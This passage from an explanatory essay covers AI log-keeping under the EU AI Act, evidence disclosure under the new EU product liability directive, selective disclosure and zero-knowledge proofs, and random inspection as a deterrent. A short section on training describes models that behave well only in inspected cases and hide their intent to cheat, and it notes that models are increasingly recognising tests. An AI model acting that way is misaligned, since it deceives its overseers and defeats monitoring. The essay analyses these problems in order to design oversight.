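None of these articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. Article 12 mentions no hashes, signatures or outside copies, so Emirdag's description of it as concerning "tamper-resistant logging" is his own interpretation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work. This may lead some companies to protect their logs against intruders, but it doesn't address a company that edits its own log. The AI Office can copy and seal records during an investigation, but this preserves them only as its inspectors find them.

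The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Cloudflare took three times as long to notice certificates that were already public, and people harmed by an AI system may take years to bring a case. A company that keeps its logs for only six months could lawfully delete them before anyone knows to ask for them.

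## European liability law and limited disclosure

A log helps an injured person only if they can get it, and the company that made the product often has the only copy. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985, lets a court order the company to disclose such evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. Each member state has to write the directive into national law. A person who sues must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

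The directive treats software as a product and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or loss of private data. The company whose clerk approved the €48,000 payment therefore couldn't use these rules against the maker of its agent. According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, the rules cover an injury caused by the AI in a self-driving car but not a chatbot's bad career advice.

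The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old law covers products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

### What a court can order

Under Article 9, a claimant who has started a court case must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is less than proving it. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the EU text, this includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant by showing that it needs it for its defence.

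The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, partly to prevent broad searches through irrelevant material. It must consider the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and especially the protection of trade secrets. But a trade secret does not automatically block disclosure. The court can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing, or let the other side see only a redacted copy. It can also require a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

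Confidentiality in one case can keep other people from learning about a defect. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments, but only those of appeal courts and the highest courts, and a settlement produces no judgment.

### The presumption against silence

Article 10 requires a court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The text doesn't mention the defendant's reasons, whereas the US presumption about lost electronic records requires intent. The economic argument that a company's silence reveals bad news holds only if listeners are suspicious enough, and Article 10 requires courts to treat silence with that suspicion.

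A court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. According to the recitals, a product that can't log its operation as the law requires fails to meet such a requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof.

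Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of it. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Missing evidence and too much evidence

These rules address two opposite tactics. A company that withholds evidence risks losing on the question of defect. If it instead buries the evidence in irrelevant files, the court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and require a clear presentation. Reading the 205,000 documents from the Cruise investigation at one minute each would take about 3,400 hours, which a large law firm can manage but an injured person's lawyer probably can't. A court could instead order a timeline of the crash, with references to the supporting documents.

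The law responds more strongly to withholding evidence than to presenting it unclearly, because the presumption applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9(1), while the power to require a clear presentation is in Article 9(6). A defendant who hands over every relevant record, but too disorganised to read, has arguably met the duty in Article 9(1), so the presumption might not apply. The recitals leave other sanctions to national law. A timeline written by the defendant can omit something, so the claimant also needs access to the underlying records.

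A claimant must also know roughly what to ask for. The duty to compile documents helps, because a claimant could request a list of all safety tests on one software version without knowing which tests exist. But national law decides how specific a request must be, and a strict court might reject this one as too broad.

Some companies may find it cheaper to withhold evidence and accept the presumption. Suppose a defect has injured 500 people with claims of €100,000 each. A document that proves the defect could cost the company €50 million if all 500 learn of it, whereas withholding it and losing the first case costs €100,000. Later claimants could request the same document and benefit from the same presumption, but each would have to sue first.

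Another gap is that a company can lawfully delete its logs before a claimant sues. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and usually no more than ten years after the product reached the market. Deleted logs are no longer at the company's disposal, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the presumption still applies.

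### How far the member states have got

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt their national laws. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, reports that Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 states had started and 13 had made no significant progress. It doesn't list Germany as finished, but Germany had published its act on 27 October, so at least three states had finished by 3 November. Sweden's government presented its proposal on 15 October, according to Regeringskansliet's *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter* (2026).

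If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't enforce it directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The directive forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker than its own unless it expressly allows them. Even so, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for how difficult proof must be, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. Eversheds Sutherland treats this change as allowed, but the article on the presumption does not expressly allow it, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

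Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order third parties, including suppliers, software providers and product safety authorities, to disclose evidence. A claimant may therefore find a copy of a record that the manufacturer has lost. But third parties can refuse disclosure to protect their own trade secrets, and their failure to disclose doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

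### An injury from a robot lawnmower

Suppose a woman in Germany buys a newly made robot lawnmower in May 2027. Its AI vision system should stop the blades when a person is near. In July, just after a software update, the mower drives into her foot and cuts it badly. The maker replies that its records show no fault.

The woman sues. She has hospital records, photographs, the app's notice of the update, and complaints from three other owners about the same update. This evidence probably makes her claim plausible, though it doesn't prove a defect. She asks for the mower's log from that afternoon, the test results for the update and any reports of similar accidents. The court would probably order these but refuse a request for every email the company's engineers wrote. The court can restrict who sees any detection setting in the log that the maker considers a trade secret. If the log is two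 million lines of sensor readings, the court can require a timeline that explains the codes.

| What happens | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The log shows that the camera detected her foot but the blades kept turning | She has direct evidence of a defect |
| The maker withholds the log | The court presumes a defect |
| The maker discloses everything, but nobody can explain why the AI system failed | She may need to show only that a defect is likely |
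| The mower couldn't keep a log, although a safety rule required one | The court presumes a defect |
| The maker lawfully deleted the log before she sued | The directive gives no clear answer |

A cut foot is a typical injury from a mower that fails to stop, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the injury. However, judges will have to decide whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. The maker could reply that she had removed a safety guard, which might reduce or eliminate her compensation. It couldn't avoid liability by proving that the fault arose after the sale, because it controlled the update.

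She might win without the log, since a court could find that a mower has obviously malfunctioned if it cuts its owner during ordinary use. Disclosure matters more for products whose failures are harder to recognise, such as a medical app that gives a plausible but wrong dose.

### Revealing part of a signed record

When a company hands over a redacted document, the reader has to trust that the visible parts match the original. Selective disclosure removes the need for that trust. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out a standard for it called SD-JWT. A JSON Web Token is a signed set of statements in a common data format. Under the standard, an issuer signs the record, a holder decides which parts to reveal, and a verifier checks those parts.

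Suppose an independent laboratory tests the lawnmower and issues a record with four fields to the maker:

| Field | Content | Does the maker reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2 | Yes |
| Stops for an adult's foot | Pass | Yes |
| Detection setting | 0.62 | No |
| Stops for a child's foot | Fail | No |

The process has five steps:

1. The laboratory combines each field's name and content with a long random value, called a salt.
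2. It hashes each combination.
3. It signs the list of hashes and gives the maker the signed list and the original combinations.
4. The maker sends a verifier, such as a shop, the signed list and only the combinations it wants to reveal.
5. The shop checks the signature, hashes each combination it received, and confirms that the result is on the list.

The shop can trust what it sees because if the maker changed the software version from 4.2 to 4.3, the hash would not match anything on the list, and the maker can't sign a new list in the laboratory's name.

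The salt prevents guessing. A test result is either "pass" or "fail", so without a salt the shop could hash both and see which hash was on the list. Fett and colleagues recommend a salt of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

But the shop can't tell whether a hidden field matters, because the hash of the failed test looks just as random as the hash of the detection setting. The standard also lets the issuer add decoy hashes that correspond to no field, so the shop can't be sure how many fields the maker has hidden. Everything the maker reveals is true and the laboratory has vouched for it, yet the shop wouldn't know that the mower doesn't stop for a child. Selective disclosure can therefore make context withholding more convincing.

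This is less of a problem when the verifier knows exactly what it needs. A shop checking a customer's age doesn't need their address, so hiding it does no harm. But the holder of a safety record may want to hide the information the verifier needs.

The solution is to limit the holder's choice of what to hide. The laboratory decides which fields the maker can hide, so it could keep every test result visible and let the maker hide only the detection setting. It could also show a field's name while hiding its content, which would make the omission obvious. Or the shop could publish a list of the fields it requires and reject any record without them. These measures work only if the laboratory or the shop knows in advance which fields matter.

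Selective disclosure could also help courts protect trade secrets. If a judge orders the maker to show the detection setting to an expert, the expert can confirm that it is the value the laboratory signed, without anyone else seeing it. The maker must still keep the original content and salt.

### Proving a statement about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The maker could prove that every test result in the record is "pass", or that the detection setting is within a legal range, without revealing the setting. This addresses the shop's worry about hidden fields, but only for the questions somebody thought to ask.

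In simple versions, the verifier asks a random question in each round, and someone whose statement is false has at most a 50% chance of answering acceptably. After 20 rounds, their chance of passing every round is less than one in a million.

Producing a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies, which is manageable for a range check but very demanding for a large AI model. Specialists also have to translate the statement into exact mathematical form, and a mistake in the translation can make the proof worthless. "The mower is safe" is harder to translate than "the setting is below 0.7". A proof also cannot correct false data. If the laboratory recorded a pass for a test it never ran, the maker could still produce a valid proof about that result.

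### When the inspected party doesn't know what comes next

A random question tests the prover only because the prover can't predict it, and inspectors rely on the same principle. An auditor who announces she will check March's payments learns little about April's. If she keeps her choice secret, a modest number of checks can affect behaviour in every month.

Suppose a violation gains a company g, an inspection happens with probability q and always finds the violation, and a company that gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty P. On average the violation brings in (1 − q)g − qP. This is zero or less when:

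q ≥ g/(g + P)

If g is 1 and P is 9, inspecting 10% of cases is enough to remove the profit. If P is 1, the inspector has to check 50%, and if P is 99, 1% is enough. In theory, a higher penalty can therefore replace many inspections.

If an inspection finds a violation with probability d, the required inspection rate becomes g/(d(g + P)). With g = 1 and P = 9, an inspector who notices half of the violations in the cases they check has to check 20% of cases. An inspector who notices fewer than 10%, as an overloaded reviewer may, can't deter anyone even by checking every case.

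The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations, and the company has to be able to pay it. Cruise's three financial penalties for its incomplete accounts came to about $2.1 million. If the chance of detection had been one in ten, they would have deterred only violations worth less than about $235,000. The suspension of its permits probably hurt Cruise far more. A start-up with few assets can't pay a very large fine, so raising the fine has little effect on it.

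The evidence from real inspections is mixed. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that people reported more income after the tax authority wrote to warn them of a likely audit. But when Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of factories, compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator had chosen itself. Local knowledge can therefore be more useful than unpredictability, although a regulator that always follows its own judgment becomes predictable.

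Random checks are also better at detecting repeated behaviour than single events. An auditor who checks ten of 100 payments at random has a 10% chance of finding the fraud if one payment is fraudulent, but a 67% chance of finding at least one fraudulent payment if there are ten. A 10% chance of discovery afterwards is poor protection against a single action that could do irreversible harm, so it would be better to review every such action beforehand.

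### Does an AI system respond to penalties?

The formula assumes that someone weighs gains against losses, which is roughly true of a company that develops or operates an AI system. The system itself has no money to lose, so a fine can change its behaviour only if people respond by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off.

Penalties can work differently during training, when developers adjust a model according to a numerical reward. If violations earn g and caught violations incur a penalty P, the same formula shows when violating lowers the model's average reward. But the reward penalises only the violations that are caught, so a model that can distinguish inspected cases from the rest may learn to behave well only in the inspected ones. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing an intention to cheat could lead it to hide the intention and continue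 cheating.

Keeping secret what inspectors will check is therefore useful only if inspected cases look like ordinary ones, and models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. Inspectors can avoid artificial tests by sampling real work, as long as they select the cases after the agent has acted. Sampling can't deter an agent that gives no weight to penalties, but it can still measure how that agent behaved.

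Suppose an agent takes 8,640 actions a day and a reviewer examines 300 of them at random. At the clerk's pace of 72 seconds each, this takes six hours. If 1% of actions were violations, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, assuming the reviewer recognises violations. But a rate just under 1% would still mean about 86 violations a day, so the operator has to decide whether that is tolerable.

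### Secret checks and public rules

The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't examine the criteria, which may be biased, out of date or wrong. A company that fails can't show that the inspector made a mistake, and secrecy also lets an inspector favour a friend. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search for likely welfare fraud and refused to disclose its risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to it. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked.

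Inspectors can often avoid this problem by publishing the rule and keeping only the selection secret. Taxpayers can read tax law without knowing whose return an official will examine. The selection can also be published afterwards in a way that lets others check it. An auditor could choose the payments, add a salt to the list, and publish the hash before she starts. When she reveals the list and the salt at the end, anyone can confirm that she didn't change the selection after publishing the hash. This doesn't prove that the original choice was random, so she could still have left out a friend's payments.

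Colorado uses a better method to audit its elections. Counties first submit their electronic records of the votes and hashes of them. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit number, which published software uses to select the paper ballots to compare with the records. The counties can't alter their records to suit the selection, and the officials can't control which ballots are chosen.

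A similar procedure could work for AI agents. A company would register hashes of its agents' action records with an outside service, and a public draw would then decide which records it had to disclose. The rest would stay confidential. Unlike the lawnmower's maker, which could choose which fields to hide, the company would have no say in the selection. If it couldn't produce a selected record, the inspector could treat the failure as a violation, much as Article 10 allows a court to presume a defect.

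Publishing the rule is harder when doing so would make the test useless. If a developer knows the questions in a safety evaluation, it can train its model to answer them without making the model safer. The evaluator could show the questions to independent experts in confidence beforehand and publish them after use. Until then, the public would have to trust the experts' judgment. Evaluators would also need new questions for every round, which is expensive and would make results harder to compare between rounds.
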